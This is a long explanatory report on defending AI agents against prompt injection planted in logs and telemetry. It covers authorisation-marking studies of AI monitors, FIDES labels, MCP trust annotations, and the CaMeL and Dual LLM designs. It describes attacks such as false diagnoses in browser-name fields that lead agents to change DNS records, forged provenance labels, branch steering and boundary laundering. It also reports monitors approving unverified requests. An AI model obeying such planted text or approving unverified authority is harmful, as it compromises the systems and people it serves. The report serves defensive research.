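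In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested how much notice 11 models take of a mark when they act as safety monitors, which approve or refuse actions that another agent proposes. The 40 requests were risky but would have been acceptable with real authorisation. One was to give a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Each request came with a note, and Hu varied what it said about authorisation. The table shows how often six of the models approved the requests.

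| Model | No claim of authorisation | Claim marked "unverified" | Claim with no mark | Claim marked "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Five of the 11 models clearly responded to the mark. The other six approved most of the requests with claims marked "unverified". Qwen2.5-3B almost never approved a request without a claim, but almost always approved one with a claim that nobody had verified. For that model, deleting the claim would have been much safer than labelling it.

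The wording of the mark also mattered. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of requests when the claim was marked "unverified" and 87% when it was marked only as reported by the requester. So marking a browser name as supplied by the visitor may not be enough unless it is also marked as unverified.

Hu also tried telling the monitors to accept only verified authorisation. This removed the problem for two Qwen models and made it worse for a smaller one. Llama began refusing many harmless requests whose authorisation was marked as verified. Most of these models are small, and the strongest current ones might do better. But a team can't assume an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

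Attackers can also forge marks. *The Envelope Layer* (2026), a study of the labels and protocol fields around an agent's messages, found more breaches when forged labels and fields looked realistic, even though the system prompt had declared incoming content untrusted. It argues that a statement about where a message came from can't prove itself, because it is part of the message. Proof has to come from outside the message, for example from a digital signature or the identity of the channel.

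Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe the same weakness in software that monitors agents. In a replay of recorded agent runs, one planted line caused a simple provenance check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by matching each tool result to the call that requested it and ignoring any text in the result about its origin.

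### Training models to respect the marks

Agent software already sorts messages by role: system, user, assistant or tool. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy" that puts the developer's instructions first, the user's second and tool output last.

Researchers at Berkeley proposed "structured queries" at about the same time. Their software separates instructions from data with reserved markers and strips those markers from incoming data, so an outsider can't forge them. They also trained a model on examples where the data contained a command and the correct response ignored it. A successor, SecAlign, shows the model one answer that obeys the planted command and one that doesn't, and trains it to prefer the second. Meta applied this method to an open model in 2025 and gave untrusted data its own message role.

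Training like this probably explains much of the newest models' improvement against prompt injection. It suits telemetry less well, because if all tool output has the same rank, the rule number that Cloudflare wrote has the same authority as the browser name that a stranger wrote. A developer could split the record into separate messages, but someone would first have to know which field belongs in which message. Such training also does little against false diagnoses, which persuade the model without giving it orders.

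Researchers who adapt their attacks to a particular defence have defeated many prompt-level defences, including ones that did well in their developers' own tests.

### Labels that software enforces

Information-flow control is an older security technique that labels data, passes the labels on to anything derived from that data, and checks them before data reaches a sensitive place. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this technique to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

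FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which specifies who may read it. Labels can apply to a whole tool result or to individual fields. The agent's software manages the labels as metadata, so a sentence in a log can't change its own label.

The combining rule is that anything derived from several inputs takes the least trusted label among them. Writing *L*(*x*) for the integrity label of *x*, a result *y* that depends on inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ has the label

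*L*(*y*) = *L*(*x*₁) ⊔ *L*(*x*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ *L*(*x*ₙ),

where ⊔ selects the less trusted of two labels. One untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted, however many trusted inputs there are. A more detailed version lists everyone who could have written each input, and combining two inputs means joining their lists.

For confidentiality, the rule lets people read an output only if they may read every input. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

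As Siu and colleagues make explicit, deciding whether an action was authorised requires knowing which inputs led to it and where those inputs came from. Labels record where inputs came from, but nobody can reliably tell which of them a language model acted on. FIDES therefore assumes that everything in the model's input affected its answer, which makes the rule strict.

Before a tool runs, the software compares the request's labels with the tool's requirements. The standard policy for a consequential action requires the choice of tool and all of its arguments to be trusted. A developer can relax this for one argument. For example, a messaging tool might need a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message body.

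Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o to test FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals. 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without policy checks. With the checks on, no attack got past them, even for the basic agent.

This is a strong result about enforcement but weak evidence about labelling, because the researchers marked every field used by any attack in the benchmark as untrusted. A real team would not know in advance which fields an attacker will use. The count of zero also excludes attacks that the policies permitted and attacks that changed the agent's text but not its actions. By default, FIDES treats a reply to the user as harmless, so it would not stop a planted sentence from making the agent leave an intrusion out of a summary.

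In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts public bug reports. If the agent follows a planted instruction to read a file of passwords, FIDES allows the read but marks the conversation private, then blocks the agent from posting a public comment. FIDES also stops the agent from writing to a file while an untrusted bug report is in its input.

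### The blocked request, field by field

Suppose the imaginary shop uses such a system, and the tool for editing DNS records requires trusted input. The log search returns the stranger's blocked request with these labels.

| Field | Who supplies the value | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Cloudflare | Trusted |
| Rule broken and action taken | Cloudflare | Trusted |
| Sender's network address | Cloudflare, from the connection | Trusted |
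| Path and query | The stranger | Untrusted |
| Browser name | The stranger | Untrusted |

The analyst's request to review blocked traffic is trusted. If the agent reads only the time, the rule and the address, its input remains trusted, because every part of it is. Once it reads the browser name, the combination becomes

trusted ⊔ trusted ⊔ trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.

The false finding then leads the model to conclude that a DNS record needs repair, and the model sends a request to change the record to the address that the stranger suggested. The request inherits the untrusted label, but the DNS tool requires a trusted one. The software therefore blocks the change, and the domain stays safe even if the model fully accepts the false finding.

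The agent can still write its report for the analyst, because reporting doesn't require trusted input, but the report is untrusted. If she then asks for the DNS change in the same conversation, the software will block her request too, because the browser name is still in the model's input. She would have to approve an exception, start a new conversation or make the change herself.

Some of the text labelled trusted is slightly less trustworthy than its label implies, because the stranger can influence it by choosing which rule to break. FIDES partly addresses this, because its labels can also record a value's type. A yes-or-no value or a choice from a fixed list can carry much less of an attacker's message than free text, so a policy may accept those values and reject free text.

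FIDES controls the calls an agent makes to its tools, so in the Sentry attack the check has to come before the agent runs the recommended command. Once a malicious package is running on a developer's laptop, it can read files and contact other machines without going through the agent's software.

### Who can write a correct label

A platform's developers are usually best placed to label a field because they know how the value arrived. GitHub has done this for its MCP server and explains its reasons in the code documentation on pkg.go.dev. It labels security alerts as untrusted because they can include a piece of the offending code, a leaked password or somebody else's description of a vulnerability. Automated build logs are untrusted because they repeat text from proposed code changes and downloaded software. A list of a project's collaborators is trusted because GitHub maintains it.

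Some labelling choices depend on assumptions about people. GitHub's server treats files in a private repository as trusted because only collaborators can add to them. But a collaborator might save a customer's bug report in the repository, and the server would then treat the customer's words as trusted.

Sentry and Datadog have a harder problem with events sent using a public key, because every field in them is untrusted. A real customer's error and Tenet's invented one would have the same label, so a policy that stopped the agent from acting on the invented error would also stop it from acting on the real one.

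Stronger identification would help with some events. If the shop's own servers signed the errors they report, the platform could distinguish these from anonymous submissions. But a signed error message may still quote what a visitor typed.

A system can label text by author if the writers have accounts. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that limits an agent to content from people with an explicit relationship to the project. This suits a software project that receives bug reports from strangers. But a firewall's blocked requests come almost entirely from strangers, so the same filter would remove most of what an analyst wants the agent to read.

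### What MCP servers can say about origin

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard field for who wrote a piece of text or how far to trust it. MCP's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, lets a server annotate content with its intended audience, priority and last-modified time. It also requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs", which is hard to apply to a security log because the suspicious text is evidence.

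The closest thing to a trust label is a hint that a tool deals with an "open world" of outside entities. The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest that clients check the output of tools with this hint for untrusted content. But the hint describes the tool rather than each part of its output, so it would apply equally to Cloudflare's rule number and the stranger's browser name. It is also on by default, which is cautious, but means that a tool may have it only because nobody considered whether it applies.

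Under the July 2026 revision, summarised in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers should identify themselves in each result. This helps a client attribute a record to Sentry, though that was already clear. None of the listed changes identifies who wrote the text inside the record.

GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal that would go much further. An early version, linked from Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, would let a server label a result with its source, mark individual items in a mixed set of search results, and require sensitivity marks to persist through a session. In March the proposal was still a draft, and the maintainers had not decided whether tool responses should carry annotations.

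Trust labels don't seem close to adoption. In their November roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers moved the next release from December to 30 March 2027 and didn't list trust labels among the planned work, though unlisted work may still be included. They are also considering dropping the existing content annotations, because most developers haven't adopted them.

In the meantime, a server can put its own labels in a general metadata field. GitHub's server does this for at least some tools. A pull request by the developer gokhanarkan adds labels to issue searches, but only for users who have switched on "Insiders" mode. The labels have no effect unless a separate service enforces them, and ordinary MCP clients aren't programmed to interpret the field.

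GitHub also gives a whole result one combined label. According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, separate labels would give a false sense of security, because once several items enter the model's input together, the model can copy any of them anywhere. This is right for software that passes the whole result to the model, but FIDES can withhold individual fields, so it needs labels that show which ones are untrusted. With a single label on the blocked request, it would have to hide the rule number along with the browser name.

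### How labels get lost

A label helps only if it stays attached when agents and people rewrite the text. Hu calls the usual failure "verification-status laundering", in which the claim is kept but the warning that nobody verified it disappears. This can happen without an attacker, because a model asked to shorten a note will often drop the part that seems least important.

Hu first looked at the rewriting alone. Among 60 summaries, between 10% and 13% had lost the warning, and a few more had weakened it. Notes condensed for an agent's long-term memory lost it much more often, between 36% and 90% of the time depending on the model. One note became an instruction to reset a chief executive's password "as per authorization".

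Hu then connected the steps. One model summarised a marked claim, another condensed the summary for storage, and a third decided whether to approve the action.

| Monitor | Risky actions approved, warning intact | Risky actions approved, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% |

The intact warning was also an imperfect defence. With it, the monitors refused about half or more of the harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-14B refused them all. After the rewriting, they refused none. The warning had made the monitors more cautious about every request but not much better at telling the two kinds apart.

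A better summariser kept some form of the warning 98% of the time, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summariser tended to state the authorisation as a fact and put the caveat at the end. Rewriting also changes a note's length and how confidently it is worded, so the lost warning can't explain the whole effect. When Hu added a warning to the end of some notes that had lost one, approval fell by 15 to 27 percentage points but remained well above the original rate.

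Shah and Kathrotia report similar results for memory. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, storing a claim gave it more authority than its source deserved. Keeping an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

People can also lose labels when they copy text. Suppose the shop's analyst copies the agent's summary of the blocked requests into a ticket for the web team, and the ticket system records her as the author. The next day a coding agent reads the ticket, and its software labels the text as coming from a member of staff. The stranger's false finding is now trusted, although every system recorded the text's immediate source correctly.

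Hu recommends storing each claim's verification status as structured data attached to the claim, so that a monitor's software can read it directly, but doesn't build such a system. In the shop, the ticket system would need to accept labels from the agent and keep them when someone copies the text, though a retyped sentence would still lose its label.

Software also needs to prevent instructions in untrusted text from causing an agent to upgrade a label. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a small programming language for agents. Its operation for marking data as trusted has no effect if untrusted data influenced the decision to use it. The stranger's browser name could lead the agent to try to mark the false finding as trusted, but the finding would remain untrusted.

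### When one line taints a whole investigation

Strict labels can block much legitimate work. Costa and colleagues measured how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
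| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The basic agent loses performance because it reads everything into one conversation, so a single untrusted item restricts it for the rest of the task. FIDES recovered some of that loss in most settings but did worse in travel, largely because GPT-4o used its extra mechanisms poorly. Using the reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's travel score to 68%, so newer models may well lose less performance.

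Some of the failures were the correct outcome, because several banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is nearly the same as what the attack tries to make it do.

A strict rule would probably hurt a security team more than an office worker, because it would stop the team's agents from acting on any alert they had read. But if agents could block addresses based on untrusted input, an attacker might get a shop to block its own payment provider.

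FIDES reduces the problem by hiding untrusted fields from the model that plans the work. In the shop's case, that model would receive the time, the rule, the address and a placeholder for the browser name. It could count blocked requests by rule, or attach the browser name to a ticket without reading the name. If a task required information about the hidden text, the planning model could send a yes-or-no question to a separate model with no tools. Planted text could still cause a wrong answer, as it did with Pandey and Bhujang's fixed answers. CaMeL, a related design, builds the whole agent around keeping untrusted text away from the planning model.

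Labels can also be applied more finely as a conversation grows. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a single summary of many turns takes the label of the least trusted turn. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted turns separately, tracking the origin of each claim, or replacing old tool results with placeholders instead of summarising them.

Another approach is to work out which inputs affected an answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds the relevant messages and generates the answer again from those alone, so the new answer doesn't inherit labels from the messages left out. A related system, RTBAS, uses models to judge which inputs matter. According to Shah and Kathrotia, RTBAS stopped every targeted attack in AgentDojo with little loss of useful work. They also warn that a model that reads untrusted text to assign labels is itself open to prompt injection.

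Finally, the software can leave the decision to a person. Microsoft's version can turn a refusal into an approval request that names the tool and the label that caused the block. Microsoft acknowledges that these requests are coarse and don't show the user everything that went into the label. The shop's analyst would see that the agent wanted to edit a DNS record after reading untrusted text. To decide well, she would also need to know that the idea for the edit came from the browser name in a blocked request. If nearly everything her agent reads is untrusted, she will see the same warning many times a day, and approving will usually be right.

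Microsoft's release has the opposite problem because it treats the output of any unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A team that connected a new log source and forgot to label it would see no warnings.

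## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

FIDES usually refuses an action only after the agent has read the untrusted text. Channel separation starts earlier and prevents untrusted text from reaching the part of the system that decides which actions to take. FIDES does some of this when it hides fields from its planning model, but other designs are built entirely around it.

### Two models and a controller

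In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. The controller passes material between the two models.

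Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email.

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1 without seeing what it contains.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
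5. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, that instruction reaches only the model that can't delete anything.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only chooses from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. The answer may still be wrong, but it can't carry a new instruction.

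Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary can also contain text that tricks the user, such as a request to paste private data into a website.

### Planning before reading

A stricter design makes the privileged model write its whole plan before any untrusted data arrives. For the shop's blocked requests, the plan might be to fetch last night's records, count them by rule, have a model without tools summarise them, and save the result in a ticket. Ordinary software then follows the plan. A planted browser name could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a DNS change because the steps are already fixed.

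Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define it for agents as being confined to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. If the plan has branches, untrusted data may determine which one runs, but it can't create a new one.

An agent that works this way is less flexible. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), a collection of such designs, accepts this in exchange for safety. In a passage reproduced in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, the researchers say general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They recommend "intentional constraints" that limit an agent to narrower jobs.

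### CaMeL

A fixed plan doesn't protect the values that pass through it. Google DeepMind researchers illustrated this with an example in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are both in the meeting notes. The plan is easy to write in advance: find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But if an attacker can write in the notes, the quarantined model may extract the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the assistant will follow the plan and send the document there.

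DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, keeps the two models and adds software that tracks where each value came from. Willison (2025) describes how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before it has seen any data.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program.
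3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an email address, it calls the quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a set format.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and passes the tags on as FIDES does.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, it may allow an email only to a recipient the user already trusts, and otherwise ask the user.

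DeepMind calls the tags "capabilities", but they are more like FIDES's labels than Hardy's tokens. Some published results come from tests with the policies turned off, so they cover attacks that change the plan but not attacks like the one on Bob's address.

### CaMeL's cost in completed tasks

*SecureClaw* (2026), *AgentSys* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) each propose a newer defence and compare it with CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES. *SecureClaw* and *AgentSys* recorded no successful attacks against CaMeL, and *Kairos* recorded very few with CaMeL's policies on. But in each test CaMeL completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as the newer defence.

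| Test | Attacks that succeeded against CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% | 61%, with SecureClaw |
| *AgentSys*, using GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 30% | 64%, with no defence |
| *Kairos*, one of three agents | 0.4% | 40% | 87%, with no defence |

With no defence, attacks succeeded 31% of the time in the *AgentSys* test and 28% in the *Kairos* test. All three papers promote a rival system, so their authors had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, but the results are similar enough to suggest that the drawback is real.

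CaMeL's policies cause some of its task failures. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL succeeded in only 18 of 48 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the policies on, because they made many tasks impossible. RANDORI, an agent built on that paper's programming language, completed roughly twice as many with its checks always on.

How much CaMeL reduces task completion also depends on the model that writes the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The AgentDojo figures for older models therefore probably overstate the drop a team would see today, although turning the policies on would make the drop larger.

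Stronger models also need the protection less. In the same researchers' security tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence, and Fable 5 let through 1.5%. A team could reasonably question giving up one task in eight to remove so small a risk. The protection might still be worthwhile for an agent that can change a domain, because the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, and a real attacker can keep revising theirs.

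### Replacing the text before the agent sees it

Pasquini and colleagues, who had fooled operations agents with false diagnoses, built AIOpsShield, a defence that sanitises what the agent reads and leaves the agent itself unchanged. It needs some preparation before the agent starts work.

1. A crawler lists the places where the application accepts input from the public.
2. A testing program sends requests to each one, with a unique marker in every field an outsider could fill.
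3. The sanitiser searches the logs, measurements and traces for the marker, which shows where outsiders' text ends up.
4. A language model writes a template for each affected type of record, separating the application's own words from the outsider's. No real outsider's text is present yet, so an attacker can't influence the templates.

When the agent later requests telemetry, the sanitiser matches each record to a template and replaces the untrusted values with placeholders such as "USERAGENT-42". The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still notice that one browser name appears in a hundred failed requests. The original text stays in the log for people to inspect.

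The preparation produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel service and 132 for the shop. The researchers then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded. This is strong evidence that the method works against those attacks, but an attacker who found a field the preparation had missed could still get text through. Pasquini and colleagues consider this unlikely because defenders can examine their own code. They also recommend checking the templates by hand, since the model that writes them can make mistakes.

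The evidence that the sanitiser does no harm is weaker. Across 12 fault scenarios, each run three times, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the sanitiser and 18 of 36 without it. The scenarios covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and neither requires reading what a visitor typed. The agent also never solved five of the 12 scenarios, with or without the sanitiser.

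For the design to work, the team must be able to find out in advance what kinds of records the application produces, the records must be structured enough for software to separate their parts, and outsiders' text must be of little use in solving the problem. An update that adds new log messages could break the first condition until the team repeats the preparation.

Security work often breaks the third. The shop's analyst can learn from a rule number that a request resembled an SQL injection, but she may need the request itself to see which table the attacker was targeting. The sanitiser would also remove most of a Sentry event sent with a public key.

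### An investigator that cannot act

A team that needs the untrusted text can have a read-only agent investigate the telemetry and a separate agent, which never reads it, make changes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) also recommends separating permission to read, to propose a change and to carry it out. This survey of network and IT operations found fairly strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change configurations, which supports automating the investigation first.

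The split achieves little if the investigator can send the acting agent a paragraph of advice, as Seer did with Cursor. Peters-Gill and colleagues reproduced the problem with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

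The plans of the coordinator and the database agent didn't change. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added an email to the plan. The researchers call this "boundary laundering".

They fixed it by dividing every call between agents into two parts. One is a message for the receiving agent's planner to read, which the interpreter rejects if any of it came from a tool's output. The other is a set of named values that the planner can use but not see. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the divided calls. The extra loss in performance was modest, averaging 3.2 percentage points on AssetOpsBench.

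A security team could get much of this benefit from a short form. For each blocked request, the shop's investigator would choose one of four verdicts and one of a few responses. Software would copy the event number, rule and sender's network address directly from Cloudflare's fields. The form would have no space for comments, because free text would let the attacker's words through again. The analyst could still read the investigator's full report separately.

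### The blocked request, redesigned

The table follows Tenet's Cloudflare attack through this arrangement.

| Step in the original attack | With a separate investigator and a form |
|---|---|
| The attacker sends a request that the firewall blocks | Unchanged |
| Cloudflare logs the false finding in the browser-name field | Unchanged |
| The agent reads the false finding | The investigator reads it, but has no tools for making changes |
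| The agent concludes that a DNS record needs repair | The investigator may conclude this, but the form has no way to express it |
| The agent changes the record to the attacker's address | Removed, because the acting agent receives neither the finding nor the new address |
| The agent reports the problem as resolved | The investigator may still describe the false problem to the analyst |

The domain is safe from this attack even if the investigator believes everything in the browser name, so the attacker gains nothing by testing the wording in private.

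An attacker could still act through the analyst, who might make a DNS repair herself if the investigator's report recommends it. Adding the sanitiser would prevent this, because the investigator would see only a placeholder. But then it couldn't warn her that somebody was planting instructions for AI agents in the shop's logs.

### When the next step depends on the text

Suppose the shop's checkout fails with an error message showing that the payment provider rejected an expired certificate. A developer would check the certificate. If the message showed a missing database column instead, they would look at last night's database update. A planner that can't read the message needs a branch for every possible error, including ones nobody has seen before.

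Most of CaMeL's failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests happened because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Some were worse than leaving a task unfinished, because when the agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for similar ones and continued with the plan. In a security investigation, the same mistake could clear the wrong laptop. Pasquini and colleagues also doubt that defences based on policies or expected behaviour suit work as open-ended as incident response.

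One response is to write much larger plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner had to anticipate what might appear, and a separate model answered yes-or-no questions about the screen while the plan ran. Plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo.

With five attempts at each task, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is better than one might expect. With one attempt it kept 28%, and an agent repairing a live service usually can't make five. Foerster and colleagues also gained a lot by giving the planner ready-made routines for common events such as cookie notices. Such routines are presumably harder to prepare for an unfamiliar break-in.

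Another approach, used by FIDES, is to plan one step at a time while keeping the untrusted text hidden. In the same study, this approach gave similar results but used about 30 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, whereas making a single plan used about twice as many.

Even a single plan costs money. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), which describes a successor called COBRA, reports costs of $0.33 per task with standard planning and $0.59 with a more thorough method. If reviewing an alert cost about the same, a thousand alerts would cost between $330 and $590, which is cheap for serious incidents but expensive when most alerts are false alarms.

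### A false value in the right place

Even a complete plan can go wrong if an attacker supplies a false value. Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for attacks that lead an agent down a harmful path its plan already contains. In one of their demonstrations, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website.

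Suppose the shop's plan is to find the network address behind an attack and block it. A stranger could write in the browser-name field that the traffic came from an address that actually belongs to the shop's payment provider. If the quarantined model extracts that address, the software will block the provider. The stranger doesn't need to add a step to the plan, because the analyst already wanted to block an address.

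False values can mislead an agent even when they aren't sentences. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have reportedly worked. An attacker reports false failures for the safe libraries and false successes for a malicious one, and the agent starts recommending the malicious one. Someone with the shop's public Sentry key might do something similar by sending thousands of invented errors that blame the latest release. If the shop had told its agent to return to the previous version whenever errors passed a limit, the agent would do so, perhaps restoring an old vulnerability, even if the error messages were hidden from it.

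CaMeL's policies are the best defense against the payment-provider attack. A policy could require that any address to be blocked come from Cloudflare's own record of the connection, which would rule out an address that a model found in a browser name. But somebody has to write and maintain such policies, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden.

The policies also depend on the interpreter's tags being correct, and Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect influence. For example, a program might mark a request "safe" and change the mark only if the browser name contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the mark can keep its trusted tag, even though the browser name determined the result. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python's flexible features, which make programs hard to analyse before they run, and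 suggests a stricter language. RANDORI's language is one attempt at this.

Policies based on origin don't stop the invented Sentry errors, because the plan is supposed to use errors from the public. A defender can compare the reported errors with evidence outsiders can't write, such as the number of completed orders. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* suggests checking whether one source accounts for most of the bad results, which would catch a careless attacker but might miss one who used many addresses.

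Asking a second model to check the values is less promising. Foerster and colleagues tried this, and also compared what the agent saw on the screen with the web page's underlying code. Versions of both their attacks got through. Widening the checks to catch more attacks also led to more legitimate actions being rejected. Shah and Kathrotia describe a compromise in which a model extracts the facts, and the decision is then based on fixed rules. This stops planted text from changing the rules, but the decision will still be wrong if the facts are false.

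### Tasks that suit separation now

Separation is practical today for routine work where the steps are known and the important values come from the platform. The shop could use it to count blocked requests by rule, open tickets, look up who owns an affected machine, or temporarily block an address that has broken the same rule many times. Blocking an address needs some care, since many innocent customers may share it.

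Sorting reported phishing emails also suits this approach. A model without tools can read each email and choose a category from a fixed list, and software can act on the choice. An attacker may get a malicious email marked harmless, so someone should check a sample of the emails marked that way, but the email can't make the system do anything beyond the actions set for those categories. The sanitiser suits operations teams whose faults mostly show up in measurements and in the application's own messages.

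A read-only agent should investigate an unfamiliar break-in, and a person should decide what to change. The untrusted text is often the best evidence, and nobody can plan the response until they have read it.

Fixing errors from Sentry falls in between. Software could check that the file names and line numbers in a report exist in the shop's code, then give the coding agent only those, while the developer reads the message. The agent would lose some useful clues, and an invented report could still send it to the wrong line. But it would look for the bug in the shop's own code and never see the attacker's "resolution".

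## Limiting what the agent can do

A team can also assume that planted text will occasionally succeed and limit the damage. It can shorten the list of actions the agent may request, narrow its permissions for each task, cut off its internet access, or require a person to approve some actions. Most of these controls work whether or not the model detects the attack.

### A list of six actions

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built a response system around a closed action list, a fixed set of actions that is all the agent can request. (XDR, or extended detection and response, is security software that monitors individual machines and can act on them.)

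In this system, a language model reads an incident and part of the log behind it. It can then ask to block a network address, kill a running process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account or run a script from a prepared template.

The model never writes a command. It chooses an action and a target, and ordinary software takes over.

1. The software checks that the action is on the list.
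2. It checks the format of the target. For a block, the target has to look like a network address.
3. It inserts the target into a prewritten command for the machine's operating system.
4. It checks that the finished command uses only approved programs and contains no special characters that could start a second command.

The system also limits how many actions it sends at once and how soon a rule can trigger another action against the same target.

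Such a list would have stopped the attacks Tenet demonstrated on Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare. If no template edits DNS records or installs packages, a model that treated the false finding as true could not act on it.

But the list still allows whatever harm its most dangerous entry can do. Deletion seems a poor choice, because an attacker could use it to destroy evidence. Quarantine has much the same benefit, and staff can undo it. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours containment, and that repairs such as patching would need a longer list or a person's approval. A list suits a coding agent even less, since much of the agent's work consists of commands that nobody could list in advance.

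### Screening what the model reads

The second part of the system is a proxy between the agent and its model, built with the NeMo Guardrails toolkit. Before the main model sees an incident, another model call checks whether the text contains an attacker's instructions. It should pass a log entry that describes a failed login and block one that contains instructions for the model. A third call checks the main model's reply for personal data and details of the internal network.

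Koutidis and colleagues compared the proxy with the same model working alone.

| | Model alone | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected, out of 200 | 25.0% | 94.5% |
| Harmless log lines blocked, out of 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Median delay | 0.31 seconds | 14.14 seconds |
| Delay for the slowest 1% of calls | At least 1.20 seconds | At least 32.90 seconds |

The detection rate is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch text written for telemetry. The researchers took 150 of the attacks from three general jailbreak collections, which test whether a model will comply with harmful requests, and embedded them in log entries. They made the other 50 by disguising prompts from the same collections, for example by swapping in Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. A false diagnosis looks nothing like these prompts, and the false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted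 got past three other detectors.

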